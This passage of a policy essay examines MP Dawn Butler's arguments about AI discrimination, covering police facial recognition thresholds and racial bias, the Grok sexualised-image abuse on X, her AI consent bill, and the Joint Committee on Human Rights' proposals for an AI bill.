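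Philp is right about the law, since someone police wrongly stop doesn't have to prove anything at a trial. But Butler was describing something that does happen on the street, and her objection is stronger as a complaint about identity checks. Sir John Whittingdale, the Conservative MP who had secured the debate, told the House about Shaun Thompson, a community worker who campaigns against knife crime. After a mistaken alert, police held Thompson for 30 minutes and made him produce identity documents. David Davis, another Conservative, pointed out that stopping people and asking for their identity cards is not normal in Britain.

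She also said anybody could end up on a watchlist, including people the police consider vulnerable. Fussey and Murray had found Met documents that allowed for this in the early trials. They also found that some entries were out of date, so officers stopped people over serious offences that the courts had already dealt with. Such an alert counts as correct because the software matched the right face.

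Butler also worried that police could quietly lower the threshold. She imagined an officer who gets few alerts at 0.6 and moves to 0.5 to get more. Whittingdale thought the police were generally using the recommended setting but agreed that nothing required them to. In the laboratory's tests, lowering the threshold from 0.60 to 0.56 raised the recognition rate from 85 to 94 per cent but made mistaken alerts more than four times as common, and most of the people mistakenly flagged were Black.

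Other parts of her speech were weaker. She said that a specialist police "super-spotter" is more accurate than the software at a threshold of 0.6, but she gave no source, and Mansfield's study did not compare the two. She also suggested that about 0.5 per cent of scans misidentify somebody, roughly 30 times the laboratory's estimate, though she admitted that she could not remember the statistic.

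Philp made a bigger mistake in comparing his own figures. He said that about 70 per cent of stop and searches find nothing, while "the equivalent figure" for facial recognition was 0.02 per cent, and that this made the technology "4,500 times less likely" to lead to an improper stop. But the first figure is a share of the people stopped, and the second is a share of the people scanned, nearly all of whom are never stopped.

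A fair comparison would use the same group both times. In the invented example above, a third of alerts were wrong, so facial recognition would do about twice as well as stop and search, which is a real advantage. In support of the technology, Philp also said that about 200 people who would otherwise have stayed free had been arrested in Croydon over some nine months, including a man wanted for two rapes. But a better average does not resolve Butler's concern about who is affected by the remaining mistakes.

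### What the Bridges ruling decided

Philp said the police were not working in a legal vacuum, citing the case Ed Bridges won against South Wales Police in 2020. He said the Court of Appeal had set out guidelines on signs, accuracy and racial bias, including a maximum false positive rate of 1 in 1,000. He described this rate as one mistake in every 1,000 people stopped, again confusing stops with scans.

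The court found fault with how the force had used the technology, as he said, but its main criticism was that the rules left officers too much discretion. Whittingdale quoted the judges' conclusion that the policies "do not have the necessary quality of law". Chiswick told the committee that the questions in the case were about who went on a watchlist and where police put the cameras. The force breached its equality duty by failing to investigate possible bias, which is different from breaking a rule that a system must have no bias.

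Neither Whittingdale's quotation nor Public Law Project's summary of the ruling contains an error limit of 1 in 1,000. The number appears in Mansfield's study as the approximate false positive rate of earlier versions of NEC's software, so Philp may have confused the study with the ruling. The College of Policing has since issued national guidance, which fills part of the gap the judges identified. Philp saw some merit in clearer national rules, though he opposed going as far as the EU.

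### Bias in the national database

The strongest recent evidence of racial bias concerns retrospective searches. In 2023 Mansfield reported that in these searches NEC's software always put the right person at the top of its list of candidates, and he told the committee that this showed no bias. But that result only covers searches for people whose photographs are in the database. When the person is missing, a system without a threshold still returns a list of other people. In Mansfield's figures, 11 of the 17 volunteers whose faces scored 0.56 or more against somebody else's were Black and two were white.

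The Police National Database, which Chiswick said the Met used for retrospective searches, runs on different software, made by Cognitec. The National Physical Laboratory (2025) tested the software for the Home Office, which published the findings that December. The software wrongly matched Asian and Black people, especially Black women, significantly more often than white people, according to CADE Project's *UK human rights committee questions police use of facial recognition on children*. At certain settings, it was 100 times more likely to wrongly match an Asian face than a white one, according to a Liberty figure cited in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), a letter to the home secretary.

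DIGIT reported that the police and crime commissioners, who oversee forces outside London, said there was no evidence that the bias had harmed anyone in an individual case, but that this was "more by luck than design". The data protection regulator was disappointed that nobody had told it about the bias sooner. These findings support Butler's general argument much better than the 81 per cent figure does, though they do not show that the Met's live cameras have the same fault.

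The Joint Committee, made up of MPs and peers, had first written in December 2025 about bias and the use of the technology on children. In a second letter, dated 19 March 2026, it passed on allegations that police had wrongly arrested men from ethnic minorities because of mistaken matches. In one reported case, police arrested an Asian man over a burglary 100 miles away. The policing minister, Sarah Jones, had told the committee that operators check the results by hand and that the Home Office had bought a new algorithm, which could run without statistically significant bias at some settings. The committee inferred that forces outside the pilot were still using the old one. It asked how many wrongful arrests there had been and whether police had to keep to the fairer settings, a question Butler had asked about live cameras.

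### More cameras before a new law

The Met has meanwhile expanded its live system. According to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025), deployments between September 2024 and September 2025 led to 962 arrests, and more than a quarter of these were of people involved in violence against women and girls. The cameras scanned over three million people in that time. No false alert led to an arrest, according to BBC News' *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*, but Jasleen Chaggar of Big Brother Watch said 80 per cent of the people wrongly flagged were black.

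That proportion is worrying, but interpreting it requires knowing how many false alerts there were and how many of the people scanned were black. If the cameras were mostly in areas with large black populations, even unbiased software would produce a high figure. A stricter threshold would then reduce the number of mistakes without necessarily changing the proportion that affect black people.

In Croydon the Met also tried cameras fixed to lampposts and similar structures. More than 470,000 people passed them in six months and police made 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). In June 2026 the Met announced plans to put such cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of the year. Its commissioner, Sir Mark Rowley, said that policing "will fail" if it cannot use technology to keep pace with criminals, according to Digital Journal's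 *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones* (2026). *Liberty slams Met on facial recognition* (Foot, 2026) reported that Liberty's director, Akiko Hart, wanted the Met to pause until a law was in place. Butler had already called for an "immediate stop" in 2023, as one of 65 parliamentarians listed in Big Brother Watch's *65 parliamentarians call for "immediate stop" to live facial recognition surveillance*.

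The Labour government accepts that the current rules are inadequate. Jones called them "complicated, inflexible and difficult to understand". In December 2025 the Home Office began consulting on a new legal framework and a single regulator for police use of biometrics, but it gave no timetable. The government also announced 40 new camera vans for England and Wales, and in March the Joint Committee asked why the vans should not wait for the new law. Legislation was still pending in September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Met Police Pushes Ahead With Facial Recognition Rollout Despite Calls for Regulation* (2026).

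If that law adopts the EU rule that Butler suggested considering, a judge could decide in advance whether a deployment was justified. But the police could still lower the threshold afterwards unless the approval or the law set a minimum.

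## AI-generated images of women and the laws Butler proposes

In January 2026, Butler wrote about users of the social media platform X who took ordinary photographs that women had posted and told Grok, the platform's AI tool, to make sexually explicit versions. She wrote that some women had reported dozens of these images. This abuse was deliberate, whereas a face-matching system can wrong people even when everyone involved wants it to be fair.

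### The Grok images

Butler attributed her figures on the scale of the abuse to The New York Times and the Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that monitors online abuse. She said Grok created 4.4 million images in nine days, and at least 41 per cent of the posts contained sexualised images of women. That is roughly 1.8 million, or 200,000 a day.

The estimate counts sexualised images, not victims. One woman may appear in dozens of them, and some may show women who do not exist. But even if only one in a hundred showed a real woman who had not consented, Grok would have produced 18,000 such images in just over a week.

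Butler wrote that X took more than a week to agree to remove the function. X had first suggested that paying subscribers would keep it, which she called "making exploitation a premium service". X then said that another rule change had solved the problem, though users were still reporting new images when she wrote.

Butler praised ministers for fast-tracking a law under which people who create sexually explicit deepfakes could go to prison for up to six months. A deepfake is a realistic fake image, video or recording of a person. Parliament had already approved an offence of creating intimate deepfakes in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, but ministers had not yet brought it into force.

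### The abuse of Black women

Butler wrote that Black women are "often the first and most viciously targeted". She had received racist AI-generated images of herself on X, which she said reproduced dehumanising tropes. She said Diane Abbott, the first Black woman to become an MP, has suffered more abuse than any other MP. People had repeatedly posted racist and sexually violent images beneath Abbott's name.

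Research supports part of this. In 2018 Amnesty International published an analysis of tweets from 2017 that mentioned 778 women politicians and journalists in Britain and the United States. Black women were 84 per cent more likely than white women to be mentioned in abusive or problematic tweets. But the study predates today's image generators, and it could not show whom abusers target first.

Butler gave no racial breakdown of the Grok images. A researcher could take a random sample of them and compare the proportion of Black women in it with the proportion among women who post photographs on X. Judging which images were the most vicious would need a separate measure. Until someone does this, her claim about AI images rests on her own experience, Abbott's, and a reasonable inference from older forms of abuse.

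Butler described the Grok case as "the automation of unchecked sexual abuse", a phrase similar to "automating discrimination". The two harms differ in the user's intent. An employer may use software that marks women down despite wanting to treat them fairly, whereas a man who asks Grok to undress a colleague wants to humiliate her, and the tool lets him do so without any skill. Butler recognised this when she wrote that people direct AI tools.

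The remedies differ too. Adding more photographs of Black women to the training data may help a passport checker read their faces correctly, but it could also make an image generator better at producing fake images of them. Victims of deepfakes often find out because the abuser posts the images, whereas a rejected job applicant may never learn that software scored her.

An image generator could do both kinds of harm. If users asked for a business portrait and the tool put Black women in more revealing clothes than white women, this would be automated discrimination in Butler's usual sense, because nobody would have requested the difference. Butler did not accuse Grok of this.

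### From a digital bill of rights to a bill on likeness

Butler had once thought it reasonable to extend existing legislation to AI, but by June 2023 she wanted new, binding rules. In January 2026 she called for a digital bill of rights that would protect people's image, voice and identity regardless of the technology used against them. She argued that laws aimed at specific technologies "will always be obsolete". The bill would put duties on users, platforms and AI developers. She also wanted Parliament to look again at requiring all users to verify their profiles, and wanted education alongside enforcement because, she said, mostly men and boys were misusing these tools.

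That autumn Butler introduced the narrower Artificial Intelligence (Consent and Misuse) Bill. In her November article, she described four parts: a requirement for consent, a right to sue, new criminal offences, and duties on AI providers.

The first part would require a person's permission before anyone generates their likeness with AI. This would cover much more than sexual images, and Butler's examples include a cloned voice that seems to endorse a product or make offensive remarks. The requirement would also cover the racist pictures of Butler, which an offence limited to intimate images would cover only if they were sexual. It would not cover a racist picture of an invented Black woman, because such a picture uses nobody's likeness.

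Such a broad rule needs exceptions. Otherwise, a cartoonist who used AI to draw the prime minister would need the prime minister's permission. Butler's article mentions no exceptions, but the Labour MP Chi Onwurah suggests exempting educational research and people who have died from a similar bill. In *Personal Data (Digital Twin)*, she proposes to ban digital replicas of people without their explicit consent. She takes her definition of consent from data protection law and says that children under 13 could not give it.

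The bill is also in tension with Butler's argument in January, when she warned against laws that target one technology. As she describes it, the consent rule applies only to AI. Someone who pasted a woman's face onto another body by hand in photo-editing software would not break the rule, although the result might look the same.

The right to sue would let a victim act without waiting for the police. She would still have to pay for the case and find out who made the image, which is difficult if the account is anonymous. Profile verification would help her identify the maker, but it would expose people with good reasons to hide their names, such as women who have left violent partners. If the conduct were a criminal offence, the state would pay for the investigation. Butler wants criminal offences to cover creating a likeness as well as spreading it, but the police are unlikely to discover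 an image that its maker never shares.

The duties on providers would probably have helped the most in the Grok case, because the provider receives the command before the image exists. It can't tell from a photograph whether the woman has agreed, but it can refuse to undress any real person, and few legitimate users would lose much. Requests for voices and ordinary portraits are harder to judge, since a request for a birthday message in somebody's voice may look just like a fraudster's. A company whose software runs on the user's own computer doesn't receive the commands, so a duty on that company would have to apply before it released the software.

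### The bill's prospects

In her article, Butler says only that she had "recently" introduced the bill, and gives neither its wording nor its stage. Because Butler is a backbencher, hers is a private member's bill, and these seldom become law. Westminster Brief's *Images (Non-consensual Recording and Distribution) Bill* (2026), a page on another MP's proposal, explains that members can present such bills without a speech, usually to register a position, and that "most do not progress". *Tech giants need ban on creating AI-powered 'digital twins,' UK lawmaker says* (Howse, 2026) reports that Onwurah's bill is unlikely to pass without government support. Butler has asked the government to adopt hers.

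That sometimes works, at least in part. In December 2024 the House of Lords debated Baroness Owen's private member's bill against taking, soliciting or creating intimate images without consent. The law professor Clare McGlynn, who helped develop the bill, explained in *Parliament Debates Proposed Deepfake Law* (2025) that it relied on the absence of consent, so the perpetrator's motive would not matter. In 2025 the government added an offence of creating intimate deepfakes to its own data legislation.

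One ally Butler names is My Name, My Face, a campaign by the law firm Mills & Reeve for a separate law of "personality rights" over faces, voices and likenesses, according to Business Quarter's *Deepfake campaign demands stronger identity rights* (2026). Another ally, the actors' union Equity, published an open letter asking for the same rights. The signatories included Judi Dench, Cate Blanchett and Ian McKellen, according to Euronews' *Judi Dench and Cate Blanchett among actors urging UK government* (2026).

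The government has so far offered less. Lisa Nandy, the culture secretary, pledged to "tackle abusive and non-consensual images", and Equity (2026) replied by asking for personality rights. An advertisement that copies an actor's voice may be neither abusive nor an image, but the actor could still lose a job because of it.

### What the bill leaves out

As Butler describes it, the bill contains no rule against biased decisions. It would not affect her two older examples, employers rejecting applications and police cameras comparing faces, because neither requires generating a person's likeness. Her article treats automated discrimination separately, as part of "a much wider challenge".

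Butler asks for openness about how AI systems work, "meaningful guardrails against discrimination", clear accountability and effective remedies. She also wants people to know when someone has used AI to create or alter content about them. A law would have to make these aims specific. For example, a "guardrail" could be a compulsory test before a company sells a system, or just a paragraph in the company's ethics policy. Butler invites readers to sign her declaration for responsible AI, but the article does not describe the declaration's position on discrimination.

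### Is existing law enough?

Matt Warman replied in 2023 that discrimination is already illegal, but he also told the Commons that transparency about the use of AI was "absolutely essential, even if we largely do not need new legislation", according to Parallel Parliament. He said that hiring and firing were "much more in need of some kind of regulation" than medical imaging.

Warman compared AI with upskirting, the practice of secretly photographing up someone's clothes. He argued that voyeurism was already a crime, but new technology had opened a loophole and Parliament was right to close it. The comparison supports a law on deepfakes quite well. He was more cautious about discrimination. An employer that records warehouse workers' temperature and movements might be able to infer that one of them is pregnant. He didn't want to ban the collection of such data, since the law already forbids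 using it to discriminate, but he thought there was a middle ground.

Butler complained in January 2026 about obsolete laws, and Paul Scully defended flexible principles out of much the same worry. But Scully left regulators to apply those principles, whereas Butler wants lasting rights that individuals can enforce.

The case of the job applicant whom shortlisting software marked down for a career break is a good test of who is right. If she claims indirect discrimination under the Equality Act and shows facts from which a tribunal could infer it, the employer has to prove that there was none. But she has to produce those facts herself, and the employer never told her that it used software.

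She also normally has only months to bring a claim, counted from the decision and not from the day she learns about the software, though a tribunal can allow longer if it thinks that fair. Data protection law gives extra safeguards to people who face automated decisions, but if a recruiter glanced at the score and pressed "reject", the firm may argue that a person made the decision.

If she does find out, and the fault lies in how the developer trained the software, the Act's employment rules still bind the employer. She can normally bring a claim against the developer only if it knowingly helped the employer to discriminate, and a developer that never tested for bias may not have known about it. The employer might try to recover its losses from the developer, but their contract may prevent this. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that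 large technology companies have "far too much freedom" to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, which are often less able to spot the risks.

A regulator can inspect recruitment software that job applicants can't. Itilekha (2026), in *Liability In Black Box*, mentions a 2024 British audit of AI recruitment tools by the Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law. The Commissioner found that some tools guessed candidates' sex and ethnicity from their names. Existing law made that audit possible, which counts in Warman's favour. But an audit of a few suppliers doesn't tell a particular woman why she was turned down for a job. For that she needs the transparency that Warman called essential, and nothing in the Equality Act requires a private firm to tell her about the software.

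### The present government's position

Labour ministers, too, rely mainly on existing law. When an MP asked in November 2025 about standard tests for bias in datasets, Kanishka Narayan also cited the Fairness Innovation Challenge, according to Parallel Parliament. This scheme supported new ways of reducing bias and helped the equality and data regulators shape their guidance.

In June 2026 Narayan was asked about introducing an AI bill to help tackle gender-based violence. According to Parallel Parliament, Narayan pointed to the Online Safety Act, which requires the AI services it covers to deal with illegal content. The Act is relevant to a woman whose colleague has made a deepfake of her, but it doesn't help the job applicant, because a rejection email is not illegal content.

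The government had promised AI legislation in the King's Speech of July 2024, but only for developers of "the most powerful" models. No bill had appeared by September 2026, according to *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026). A bill limited to those models might not have covered the applicant's case, since a program that scores CVs can be quite simple.

### The human rights committee's proposals

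The Joint Committee on Human Rights published its AI report on 14 September 2026. The committee had heard about sexualised deepfakes of women and girls, profiling of prisoners that disproportionately affected Black and minority ethnic people, and systems that flagged workers for discipline without reasonable cause. It concluded that the law was "patchy and confused" and asked for a dedicated AI bill.

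The committee's proposals come much closer than Butler's own bill to addressing her argument about discrimination. Organisations whose systems significantly affect people would have to disclose when they use AI and for what purpose. Both developers and users would have to take steps to prevent unacceptable risks to human rights, and high-risk systems would need approval before anyone could supply or deploy them. The committee would also ban some uses, as Butler urged in 2023. Rijo reports that the proposed bans include software that infers emotions, which could cover a tool that scores an applicant's enthusiasm from her face.

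The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), a summary of the report, adds that "the mere presence" of a person in the process is not meaningful human involvement. This would weaken a firm's defence if its recruiter had only pressed a button.

The duty to disclose would be the biggest change for the applicant, because she would know there was something to challenge. Disclosure alone might not be enough for her to win, since an explanation that "we use AI to rank candidates" does not show that 40 men and 20 women reached the shortlist. She would also need figures like those the science committee asked companies to publish in 2024.

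The new law's effect on recruitment software would depend largely on how it classified the software's risk. The committee wants lighter rules for low-risk systems, such as those that do simple administrative tasks, and an employer might well describe sorting CVs as one of these tasks. The EU's AI Act, which the committee suggests as a starting point for the duties on companies, treats recruitment as high-risk.

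The committee also wants a single independent AI regulator with power to punish wrongdoing. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* reports that at least 13 British regulators have responsibilities involving AI, but none deals only with it. The regulators who appeared before the committee in February 2026 warned that legal powers alone would not be enough. Without the money to hire people who can test software, a new regulator would give the applicant a clearer place to complain but little other help.

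The committee goes far beyond Butler's bill by proposing to ban the development of very powerful systems, including artificial superintelligence, that risk causing widespread harm and could escape human control. Ministers could reject that ban and still accept the duty to tell job applicants about AI, but the more dramatic danger may take up most of the government's attention. Liberty's *The harms are here* (2026), published two days after the committee's report, warned against letting panic about future harms distract from those that have "already arrived".

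On 23 September Narayan, by then a minister of state who attends cabinet, wrote to the chair of the Commons business committee about AI regulation. Narayan (2026) called safety and security the government's "overriding priority" and said it was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". This wording allows for an AI bill but does not promise one. The letter does not mention discrimination.

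The government's formal response to the human rights report was due by 14 November. Three days later, campaigners and researchers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to complain that it had not arrived. In their letter, which the campaign group Open Rights Group republished as *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), they said they feared the government "systematically overlooks" AI's effects on human rights. The next day, the business committee published its own report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which lists liability and redress among the gaps in the current rules.
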